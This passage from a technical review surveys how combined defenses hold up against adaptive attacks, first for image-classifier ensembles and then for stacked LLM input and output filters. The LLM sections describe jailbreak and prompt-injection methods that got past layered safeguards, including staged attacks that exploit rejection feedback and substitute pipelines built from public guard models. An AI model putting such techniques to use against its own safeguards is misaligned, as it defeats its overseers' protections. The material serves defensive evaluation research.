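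The new attack makes the gradient less noisy in three ways. It averages the network's raw scores before computing the error, whereas the standard attack computes an error for each random draw and averages the errors. It gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that vary less between draws. It also uses an improved form of momentum, which combines the directions of earlier steps over several time spans so that random jumps partly cancel out. On Imagenette, the improved momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without any momentum reduced it to 51%. All three together reduced it to 6.3%, after more than a thousand steps.

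On CIFAR-10 the new attack lowered accuracy by only four points more than the standard one. A normally trained network has 0% accuracy under attack at this distortion, so the defense's 29.9% is a real improvement, at least against these attacks. The defense also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points. Both tables report average accuracy over random draws. An attacker who can resubmit an image until the defense fails on one draw would do better, but Sitawarin and colleagues only mention this case and do not study it.

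### Many classifiers, one per transformation

BaRT uses a single network for all its transformations. In *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, Meng, Su and colleagues trained a separate network for each transformation. Their framework, Athena, used 72 transformations of MNIST digits, including rotations, shifts, compression and added noise, and combined the networks' answers by voting or averaging. They presented it as a reply to He's group, whose ensembles they described as having fewer than three members, but the group's 2017 study included a stack of three detectors and an ensemble of 21 networks.

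Some of their evidence for using many members comes from an "ideal ensemble," which counts an image as correctly classified if at least one member gets it right. On one set of heavily altered digits, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 95% as they added members. A real system has no way to identify which member is right, and none of their actual ensembles got above 50% on those digits. They intended the ideal ensemble only as a demonstration.

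They tested four kinds of attacker on MNIST:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | The undefended model only | Accuracy rose in every test, in one case from 3.4% to 98.6% |
| Black-box | Can query the ensemble and train a copy of it | A majority vote kept accuracy above 50% on 33 of 36 sets of images |
| Gray-box | Every member, but not how they combine | Accuracy of the vote fell as low as 16% |
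| White-box | Everything | Accuracy of the vote fell as low as 6% |

The zero-knowledge test is static. The gray-box and white-box tests are adaptive, but the low figures came only with very large changes to the images. In the white-box test, the L2 distortion averaged 85% of the original image's L2 norm. When distortion was limited to 40%, an altered image fooled only about a tenth of the members, and the vote stayed above 90% accurate.

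But the attack was also crude. It picked one member at random, took a single large step against it, added the result to the image and repeated this with another member. It never searched for one change that fools many members at once, as He's group did against the 21 specialists. It also tried to fool 65 of the 72 members, although just over half are enough if they agree on the same wrong digit. The robustness at moderate distortion may therefore be due as much to the crude attack as to Athena.

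Meng's group also pointed out that the white-box examples took about 610 seconds each to make and that a detector from Feinman's group caught 89.8% of them. Carlini and Wagner had evaded that group's detectors in 2017. The attack on Athena was not designed to evade the detector, so this was a static test.

A later version, *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020), dropped the claim "can be Strong" from the title and added tests of a 22-member ensemble on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With distortion limited to 5% of the image's size, the same kind of attack beat the ensemble's vote on 7.4% of images. With a limit of 27.5%, it beat the vote on 71.8% of images and fooled 18 of the 22 members on average. Another attack averaged the gradients of all the members the attacker knew. Its success grew with the number of known members, without any increase in distortion.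 Meng and colleagues expected this and stressed the extra computation the attack took.

Memory use grows in proportion to the number of members, but the members can run in parallel, so an answer takes about as long as the slowest member.

### Networks trained to make different mistakes

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. The original papers for almost all of them included some kind of adaptive test. Three of the thirteen were ensembles, and the re-tests show that even small flaws in a test can make a weak defense look robust.

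One ensemble borrowed error-correcting codes from communications engineering. Every class gets a code word, a string of zeros and ones, and each network learns to predict one digit of it. If "cat" is 01101 and the networks output 01111, the system still picks "cat" as long as no other code word is closer. An attacker should therefore have to fool several networks that have learned different tasks. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255).

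In a test at a perturbation limit of 0.5, the defense still got nearly 40% of images right. A change of that size can turn any image uniform gray, so a working attack would have brought accuracy to zero. The code squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, and then took a second logarithm to calculate the error. When Tramèr's group replaced these steps with a simpler error function based on the gap between scores, accuracy fell below 20%. Trying each wrong class in turn, from five random starting points, brought it under 5%.

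The ensemble diversity defense used a different kind of training. It rewards the members for disagreeing about how likely the various wrong labels are, which should make it harder for one change to push them all toward the same mistake. The designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01. Their attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tramèr's group changed little except the settings:

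| Change to the attack, each added to the previous ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack, which starts at a misclassified image and moves back toward the original | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three versions of a network that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. This doesn't match the voting rule, since fooling two networks is enough, and they had planned to improve the attack. The simple version was sufficient, cutting accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The designers had reported 13.5% at a limit three times as large. Attacking the average works poorly when the defense picks a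 network at random, as the tests of randomized pairs showed, but a change that fools the average of three voters will often fool two of them.

They concluded from the error-correcting codes that combining networks is "extremely error-prone", but that a simple attack on the combination, once found, often works. They mainly meant errors in testing. Each added component is another place where the gradient can get lost, and the designer mistakes that for robustness.

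### When the attacker can mix too

Defenders can choose among defenses at random instead of relying on one combination. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat the choice of defense as a game in which both sides can randomize. They first tested how well attacks transfer between published defenses, including BaRT and adversarially trained networks. On average, an adversarial example made for one defense fooled another only 21.6% of the time. Choosing a defense at random should help when transfer is this low.

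The framework, GaME, begins with a table of accuracies. Let $r_{d,a}$ be the accuracy of defense $d$ on images altered by attack $a$, and $\lambda_d$ the probability that the defender uses $d$. The defender wants the probabilities that give the best result against the worst attack:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{a}\ \sum_d \lambda_d\, r_{d,a}$$

A standard method, linear programming, solves this quickly. An invented example shows how it works:

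| | Attack aimed at A | Attack aimed at B | Attack aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 45% | 80% | 50% |
| Defense B | 75% | 40% | 45% |

If every attack targeted a single defense, using A alone would guarantee 45%, using B alone would guarantee 40%, and using each half the time would guarantee 60%. Adding the attack that targets both lowers the best guarantee to about 49%, with A used six times in seven. The benefit of mixing depends heavily on how well the attacker can fool several defenses at once.

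Attackers benefit from randomizing for a similar reason. If the defender knew which attack was coming, it would use only the defense that resists that attack best. But once the attacker knows the defender's probabilities, some single attack is always as good as any mixture.

Rathbun's group therefore wrote new attacks, including one that follows a weighted sum of the gradients of several defenses and adjusts the weights during the attack. On CIFAR-10, the defender could draw from seven defenses, either singly or in small groups that voted. Against the worst attack, the best single defense was 45% accurate and the mixture was 63% accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of downsized ImageNet photographs, the figures were 11% and 24.5%. The mixture's accuracy on unaltered images was 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on Tiny ImageNet, so ordinary users did not lose much.

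In another version, the group rejects an image when no single label gets the most votes. Accuracy under attack rose to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.4% on Tiny ImageNet, counting a rejection as a success. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to 82.9% and 67.3%, because rejecting a harmless image counts as an error. A system that rejected everything would have a perfect score under attack, so Rathbun and colleagues included "no attack" as one of the attacker's options, which forces the solution to balance accuracy on attacked and unaltered images.

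The guarantee covers only the attacks in the table. A better attack adds a column, as in the example, and can only lower the result. The entries also depend on how strong each attack is. The paper's list of single defenses gives BaRT an accuracy of 15% with five transformations and 43.5% with ten, but another table gives 8.2% and 23.2% under the strongest attack. The 63% is good evidence that mixing helps against known attacks, but weaker evidence that it helps against a new attack designed for the mixture.

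### Combining the layers of one network

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan of Google DeepMind tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single network. The network receives several copies of the image together, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, small shifts, and slight changes in contrast and color. The idea came from the constant small movements of the human eye.

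The second part relies on their observation that an attack usually fools only the last layers of a network. When a network classifies an altered photograph of a dog as "car", its earlier layers often still respond to it as a dog. They therefore attached a small classifier to each of several layers and combined the classifiers' predictions.

Plain averaging would let one very confident layer decide the result, so they designed a rule called CrossMax. Suppose three layers give these scores, and an attack has corrupted the last one:

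| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 |
| **Average** | **3** | **8.7** |
| Layer 1, after subtracting its highest score | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2, after subtracting its highest score | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3, after subtracting its highest score | −20 | 0 |
| **Median** | **0** | **−1** |

Averaging the scores gives "car", while taking the median gives "dog". CrossMax also subtracts the highest remaining score in each column, which is zero for both columns here. When combining layers, it uses a score near the top of the ranking, such as the third highest, instead of the median.

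"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" reported that its best models without adversarial training classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised this to 78% and 51%, higher than any published model at the time. Changes optimized against the model also tended to look like the target class to a person, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

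Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The larger models were not public, so they trained their own with the released code. These models had 61.8% and 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The error surface around an image was full of spikes, mostly because of the defense's randomness. They also replaced the final layer so that an adversarial example was certain to exist near every image. The original attack code found one only 60% of the time, which showed that the attack was too weak.

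CrossMax was a major part of the problem. Its output depends on one layer's score at a time, and which layer that is keeps changing as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had wanted this effect, because it gives the attacker a moving target, but it also masks the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and relied on transfer to the real one:

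| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 plain gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding transfer from the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding averages over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more steps, more draws and a different error function | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and another of similar design | 10.9% | 13.6% |

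These figures come from 100 test images, averaged over ten runs, so differences of two or three points mean little. The tests did not cover the versions with adversarial training.

The first version of this re-test contained an error. Each stage of the attack applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after ten stages a color value could have moved by 80/255, nearly a third of its full range. Fort found the mistake, and Zhang's group corrected the results and thanked him. The group now saves the altered images and checks them with a program that is independent of the attack. This kind of bug makes a defense look weaker than it is, the opposite of gradient masking's effect.

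### How much robustness remained

In several cases the combination kept some robustness under the strongest attack. The useful comparison is with a simpler model tested at the same distortion limit:

| Combination | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned random transformations, CIFAR-10 | 29.9% | 45% to 47% for single adversarially trained models |
| The same with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 45% to 47% |
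| Tuned random transformations, Imagenette | 6.3% | 33% to 37% for single adversarially trained models |
| The same with adversarial training, Imagenette | 8.7% | 33% to 37% |
| Mixup Inference, CIFAR-10 | 43.9% | 42.5% for the same model without it |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-10 | 10.9% | About 73% for the best published model in 2024 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 13.6% | About 43% for the best published model in 2024 |
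| GaME mixture without rejection, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 45% for its best member |

Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defenses Tramèr's group studied, blends the input with other images at random and averages the model's predictions over the blends. Its designers reported about 57% accuracy against their adaptive attack, which generated adversarial examples separately and then averaged them. Tramèr's group instead averaged the gradient at every step of the attack, which cut accuracy to 43.9%. Almost all of that comes from the underlying adversarially trained model.

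Adding adversarial training to a combination did not reliably help either. Adversarial training works only as well as the attack that generates its training examples. Sitawarin's group could run only 50 attack steps per training example, but beating the defense took more than a thousand. Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly found the same problem in combined defenses that were less robust than adversarial training alone.

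The GaME mixture is the only entry that clearly beats its best member. Unlike the others, it starts with some members that are fairly robust by themselves and fail on different images. But its 63% comes from its designers' own attacks. The designers' own figures for Mixup Inference and *Ensemble everything everywhere* fell when other researchers ran stronger attacks.

These defenses are not a random sample, because researchers tend to re-test the ones with striking claims or suspicious-looking results, and Tramèr's group picked theirs to illustrate different ideas. The record therefore doesn't prove that every large combination is weak, but it does show that the number of parts is a poor guide to a defense's strength, and computing time a poor guide to a test's quality. Raff's group spent almost a year of machine time on BaRT, and the result changed by half when Sitawarin's group calculated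 the gradient properly.

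## Experiments on stacked safeguards for language models

In the usual pipeline for a language model, a harmful request has to get past three layers in order: the input filter, the main model's own training to refuse, and the output filter. These layers are more likely to fail on different attacks than three detectors that examine the same image. Suppose someone wants instructions for making a poison and disguises the request as a chemistry exercise. The disguise may fool both the input filter and the model. But the answer has to contain usable instructions to help the attacker, so the output filter may still catch it. McKenzie and colleagues tried to preserve this advantage by having their output filter read only the answer, since a filter that also read the prompt might be fooled by the same disguise.

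In one study that tested many combinations of safeguards, the best ones stopped nearly all of the existing attacks run against them. But in another study, an attack designed for one particular stack got past it most of the time.

### Existing attacks on many combinations

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses against 19 published jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They divide the pipeline into six stages: training the model, filtering the prompt, modifying the prompt, intervening while the model writes, revising the answer, and filtering the answer. They tested defenses that filter the prompt, modify the prompt, or filter the answer, because an operator can add these without access to the model's weights.

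The number of attempts matters a great deal in such tests. Vicuna, an older open model, answered 58% of harmful requests when the researchers simply asked up to five times, and 98% when they asked up to 80 times. Luo and Han therefore gave every attack in the same family the same number of attempts per harmful goal, from 5 to 80 depending on the family. A goal counts as reached if any attempt succeeds. With $D$ as the set of goals, $q$ as the number of attempts, and $I_{d,i}$ equal to 1 if attempt $i$ at goal $d$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, the attack success rate is

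$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\ \max_{i \le q}\ I_{d,i}$$

They then narrowed the field in four steps:

1. They ran all 19 attacks on six models without added defenses and kept five that worked well. They dropped a whole family that did worse than plain asking on the more advanced models.
2. They measured how much each defense, and each combination within a stage, lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests. Among combinations of the same size, they kept the four that did the least damage.
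3. They ran the five attacks against the surviving defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Both models are easy to attack, which leaves more room for a defense to show an effect.
4. They joined the best choices from each stage into longer pipelines, and again compared quality first and security second.

The score for a defense is the percentage by which it lowers an attack's success rate, averaged over the five attacks. If an attack reaches 80 goals out of 100 without the defense and 4 with it, the reduction is 95%. Another language model judged quality by comparing each system's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. A 9% drop in quality means that a system that used to win 80% of these comparisons now wins about 73%.

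Luo and Han recommend three combinations for operators with different priorities:

| Priority | Input filters | Prompt modification | Output filters | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Safety reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Quality | Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | None | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
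| Low memory | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

They conclude that no single defense is best everywhere, but that well-chosen combinations give substantial safety with little loss of quality. The safety result held on two newer small models with a mostly different set of harmful goals. The largest stack cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the smallest cut it by 90.4% and 84.8%, respectively.

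The harm to ordinary users is harder to judge because the smallest stack did best on one measure and worst on the other. It wrongly rejected only 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones, while the two larger stacks rejected 7% to 8%. But it lowered answer quality on ordinary instructions the most, by 6.3% on one model and 10.1% on the other. The largest stack hardly changed answer quality.

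### How much each extra layer contributed

Adding more filters at the same stage gave diminishing returns. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, used separately as output filters, reduced attack success to 33% and 29% of its original level. Together they reduced it to 16%, compared with about 10% if their failures had been independent. Four output filters together reduced it to 12%, compared with less than 3% if their failures had been independent.

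Combining input and output filters worked better. In the quality-focused stack, the two input filters cut attack success to about 18% of its unfiltered level, and the two output filters cut it to 16%. If the two pairs failed independently, all four filters together would cut it to about 3%, but they cut it to 5.4%. These comparisons are rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and two models, but they fit the idea that filters applied to different texts share fewer failures than filters applied to the same text.

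The input pair alone lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 7.0%, the output pair alone by 7.4%, and all four filters together by 7.8%. Using both pairs therefore reduced quality little more than using one, even though each pair caught roughly two thirds of the attacks that got past the other.

For prompt modification, the order of the steps mattered. Adding sample refusals to the prompt and then a safety reminder cut attack success by 30.5%, while the reverse order cut it by 21.9%. Luo and Han chose the best defenses for each stage separately, which guarantees the best overall pipeline only if the stages don't affect one another. They acknowledge that defenses with mediocre results in their own stages might work well together.

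A stack's strong overall result also doesn't prove that every layer helps. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter alone allowed no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each, and a full stack that included the filter allowed none either. Without the filter, the rest of the stack leaked on 23 of 5,000 attacks, so the other layers were fairly strong. But the experiment can't show that they add anything to the filter, because the filter never failed.

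### What a fixed set of attacks can and cannot show

Luo and Han's test uses black-box, single-turn attacks, in which each attempt is one message with no earlier conversation. Such tests are good at ruling out weak stacks, because if published attacks get past a stack, it is inadequate and nobody needs to design a better attack to show this. The results also estimate how well a stack protects against people who copy known jailbreaks, who are probably the most common attackers.

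The results give little evidence of how the stack would hold up against an attacker who studies it. Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success against models without added defenses, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defenses. One of the five is called "Adaptive", but they used a ready-made template from its inventors, so it was a static attack here too. They did not choose attacks to suit the defenses because doing so could look like cherry-picking. That is a sensible rule for comparing defenses fairly, but a real attacker can choose whichever attacks work best against the stack.

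Averaging over five attacks also makes the defense look stronger than it is. If a stack stops four attacks completely and only halves the success rate of the fifth, the average reduction is 90%, but an attacker who tries all five will soon settle on the one that still works.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that act on the prompt, found that single-turn results did not predict multi-turn results on any of six models. Each single-turn defense also made at least one attack more successful.

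The effect of an added safeguard can also depend on the main model. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests multi-turn attacks on language-model agents that operate a safety-critical control room. Adding a defense layer run by a language model to a full set of guardrails cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% when the agents used GPT-5.4-mini, but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% when they used Claude Haiku 4.5. Luo and Han's stacks also worked on two newer models, but the *NRT-Bench* results are a reason to repeat the test for each new model and use.

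### An attack designed for the stack

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether stacks that look secure are robust or have only faced attacks not designed for them. They put input and output filters around Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model. Every filter had to be smaller than the model it protected, since a commercial service would not want to spend more on filtering than on generating the answer. In all their comparisons, each pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests.

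The experiments used two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313 requests on a wide range of topics, and many of the requests could have an innocent purpose. ClearHarm contains only requests with no innocent interpretation, so answering one would require giving information that could cause severe harm. An attack counted as successful only if a language model judge gave the answer the highest possible harmfulness score.

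The team began with three existing attacks, none designed for a stack. Pipelines built from publicly available guard models often failed, and most did worse on ClearHarm than on the milder set. The best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model that the team prompted with a few examples. It beat ShieldGemma, a specialized guard model that Google built from the same base model. On ClearHarm, the strongest existing attack never got past the Gemma 2 pipeline.

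The team then designed an attack that dealt with the layers in turn:

| Attack on the Gemma 2 pipeline | What the attacker could observe | Success on ClearHarm | Computing time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing attack | Not designed for the pipeline | 0% | None reported |
| Staged attack | Which layer blocked each attempt | 71% | 507 GPU-hours |
| Attack prepared on a substitute pipeline | Only the final response, apart from checks to pick the best version | 33% | 15 GPU-hours |

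The first and third attacks made up to 40 attempts at each request, as did the staged attack once it was ready. The 71% comes from the best of four versions, which is fair to report because an attacker would also use the best one.

The attack that succeeded 33% of the time had a small advantage that a real attacker in this position would lack. The team prepared the attack on a pipeline it controlled, but to save time it chose the final version by checking candidates against the target's individual filters. McKenzie and colleagues argue that testing candidates against the whole pipeline would also work, but would require more trial and error. However, their method optimized most parts of the attack separately, and optimizing them together might have produced a higher success rate than either figure.

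They still think the stack gave partial protection. The staged attack succeeded less often against the full pipeline than the best existing attack did against the model without filters. The changes needed to get past the filters sometimes interfered with getting a useful answer from the model. An attacker who had to get past all three layers therefore had a weaker attack on the model itself, much as an image attacker has to accept more distortion. The staged attack also took considerably more effort, since the existing attack needed no preparation specific to the target.

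In the plain-language summary *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) list several reasons not to apply the figures directly to commercial systems. The models were probably much smaller than commercial ones, the requests were in English and about weapons, and the filters lacked the extensive training data that companies use. Other conditions favored the defender, especially the 15% refusal rate.

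The output filter also read complete answers, whereas many services show an answer as the model writes it, so their filters have to judge partial text. The researchers say the attack prepared on a substitute pipeline would not work against this kind of filter. But such a filter can let through the beginning of a harmful answer before blocking the rest, and an attacker might piece together several beginnings. Commercial stacks therefore need their own tests. The researchers report that attacking individual components also revealed weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

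### What attackers learn from a rejection

The staged attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. A combination lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 300 tries, because they can solve the dials one at a time. Feedback about each layer helps an attacker in the same way, though filters don't separate as neatly as dials.

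McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all rejections look alike. When a filter blocks a request, the main model can write the refusal, so that the user can't tell whether the filter or the model objected. Response times can also reveal where a request was blocked, because one stopped by the first filter would normally come back sooner than one that reaches the last. Sending every request through every stage hides the difference, but the operator then pays to generate answers that nobody will read. When the team tested Claude Opus 4, its interface reported which component had blocked a request. For GPT-5, an attacker could infer this from indirect signs over several requests.

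Hiding the source of a rejection doesn't stop an attacker who practices on a substitute. The researchers have two recommendations for that case:

- **Restrict access to the filters.** Developers should not release the filter's weights or those of a close relative, or offer the filter as a separate public service. Otherwise attackers can test prompts against it without ever touching the real system.
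- **Make the filters unlike public models.** Training them on private data, or starting from an unpublished model, makes it less likely that an attack built on a public model will transfer.

These recommendations matter for anyone who adopts the stacks that Luo and Han recommend, because all five filters in those stacks are models that anyone can download. An attacker who knows or guesses the combination can assemble a copy and attack it in private, with better information than was available in the staged attack.

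Keeping a defense's design secret makes attacks harder but does not remove the inputs that get through. The attack prepared on a substitute pipeline worked on a third of the requests, even though the team used the target's individual filters only to choose the final version. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports a second measurement, on MELON, which protects AI agents against prompt injection. MELON runs the agent again without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design and 95% with it.

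### Published defenses before and after adaptation

MELON is one of the 12 published defenses in that study. Carlini and Tramèr, who had re-tested many of the image defenses described earlier, worked on the study with researchers from several AI companies and universities. Another of the defenses, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for a standard set of fixed attacks, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

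*The Attacker Moves Second* mostly examines one defense at a time, but it also tested several detectors around two models, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, which is a version of the same model. Using a detector with MetaSecAlign amounts to a two-layer stack. The table shows how often a fixed attack and an adaptive attack succeeded on 80 scenarios:

| Defense around the model | Ordinary model, fixed attack | Ordinary model, adaptive attack | Trained model, fixed attack | Trained model, adaptive attack |
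|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 5% | 96% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 4% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 6% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 4% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 0% | 64% |
| MELON | 23% | 95% | 0% | 84% |

Against the adaptive attack, adding the trained model changed the success rate by more than five points only when it was combined with MELON. For the other defenses, it changed the rate by a few points at most, and a different outcome in a single scenario moves the rate by more than a point. Someone who tested only the fixed attack would conclude that combining the trained model with any of these defenses almost solves the problem.

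The second layer did make the attacker work harder. In the scenarios where the attack succeeded, the median number of attempts was two to six times higher with the trained model than with the ordinary one, rising from 45 to 93 with PIGuard and from 13 to 77 with MELON. This increase helps a service that limits attempts or watches for repeated failures, but it helps little if the attacker can automate a hundred attempts, as these attacks did.

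With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the system completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard, the strongest detector. PIGuard still let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

Automated attacks may understate how vulnerable defenses are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a search program and participants in a public competition both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The program succeeded on 69% of these, while at least one participant succeeded on each. According to the paper, stacking more detectors does not fix the underlying weakness, though detectors remain useful against unsophisticated attackers.

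### Reconciling the two designs

The results from Luo and Han and from McKenzie and colleagues are compatible. McKenzie's team tested a pipeline that let through nothing from the best existing attack but 71% from a staged attack designed for it. If they had stopped after the first test, they could have reported a complete success. Luo and Han's cut of 97.4% is equivalent to the result of that first test. In terms of the earlier calculation, it estimates an average over existing attacks, while the staged attack searches for the worst case.

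Which figure matters depends on who is likely to attack and how much harm one successful attack would do. The operator of a shopping assistant mainly faces people who paste in jailbreaks they found online, so a stack that stops 95% of known attacks is useful, and the main question is whether the loss in answer quality is acceptable. A developer trying to keep a model from helping with a chemical weapon has to plan for a patient attacker who needs only one good answer and for whom 507 GPU-hours is a small expense.

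No one has published a staged attack on Luo and Han's recommended stacks, so their strength against one is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), which tested three of the same filters individually on 50 harmful prompts. The attacker had full access to each filter:

| Filter | Caught under a generic attack | Caught under an attack aimed at the filter |
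|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |

The test shows a problem with choosing a stack by its results against fixed attacks. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard look equally good in the middle column, but WildGuard catches eleven times as many prompts in the last column. A designer can use existing attacks to rule out weak combinations with little effort, but needs attacks aimed at the remaining ones to decide which is strongest. The test doesn't show that one prompt could beat all three safeguards, and an attacker who had to fool them together might do worse.

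## Measuring whether safeguards fail together

Luo and Han's filters stopped fewer attacks together than they would have if their failures had been independent, but averages over attacks can't show which weaknesses the filters shared. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) looks for shared weaknesses without experiments, by comparing seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven ways they can fail. Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed tested for them experimentally in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*. They measured how much the safeguards' failures overlapped when each was attacked separately, how much they overlapped on shared prompts, and how strong the complete stack was.

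### Seven safeguards and two attacks

The main experiments protected Vicuna-7B. The researchers chose a model that is easy to attack because they could not measure correlation between the failures of safeguards that never failed. They then repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

They attacked each safeguard with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, using two adaptive attacks. One is a genetic search, which tries many versions of a prompt and breeds new ones from the best. The other, here called the rewriting attack, uses a language model that reads the target's reply and revises its own prompt. It tried about 24 versions per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. Three runs with different random seeds gave 300 attempts per safeguard and attack. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on Vicuna:

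| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic search | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token filter | Blocks prompts with odd surface features, without using a model | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations midway through the model | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the model | 75% | 21% |
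| Refusal prompt | Adds a system prompt that encourages refusals | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation vote | Runs four copies of the prompt with random character changes and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the response | 3% | 19% |

Against the genetic search, five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference, while the guard model stopped nearly everything. The rewriting attack got past the guard model about six times as often as the genetic search did, with a thirtieth of the attempts. An attacker who tried both would have beaten the guard on 64 of the 300 attempts, or 21%. The refusal prompt was useless against the genetic search but was the best safeguard against the rewriting attack. A designer who tested with only one attack would have ranked these two safeguards in the wrong order for the other.

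### How well an attack agrees with itself

Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. If an attack succeeds on the same easy requests every time, two safeguards that do nothing will appear to fail together. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard and correlated the results. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. If two runs each succeed on 74 of 100 requests, a correlation of 0.62 means that both succeed on about 67 of them, compared with 55 if the runs were independent.

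No pair of safeguards failed together measurably more than the unprotected model did with itself. Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which would look like strong evidence of shared blind spots if there were no control. Only five exceed the control's correlation of 0.620, by at most 0.026. That is much less than the spread of 0.094 among the control's own three estimates, and the uncertainty interval for a typical pair is 0.343 wide. The six pairs that include the guard had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110, mainly because the guard failed too rarely for its failures to coincide with those of the other safeguards.

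The control also shows that the experiment could easily have missed a weakness specific to one pair of safeguards. Two runs against exactly the same system correlate at only 0.620, so two identical safeguards would not have scored much higher. The standard correction for this noise divides a pair's correlation by the square root of the product of the two safeguards' reliabilities, where reliability is how well repeated attacks on the same safeguard agree. For eight of the 21 pairs the corrected value exceeds 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the observed values were already about as high as the noise allowed.

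### What the difficulty of a request explains

To estimate how much of the overlap comes from some requests being easier to attack than others, the researchers compared requests that were equally easy for the attack on the unprotected model. This lowered the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for about 71% of it. The estimated share was 83% under a statistical model that gives each request the same difficulty level for every safeguard.

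The safeguards are still not independent. As with Littlewood and Strigini's intrusion detectors, requests that are hard for both are enough to make them fail together more often than independent safeguards would. Suppose two safeguards each let through 73% of the requests. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 53% of requests, but with a correlation of 0.585, both fail on about 65%. This increase is the same whether the correlation comes from a shared flaw in the filters or from requests that the model answers too easily.

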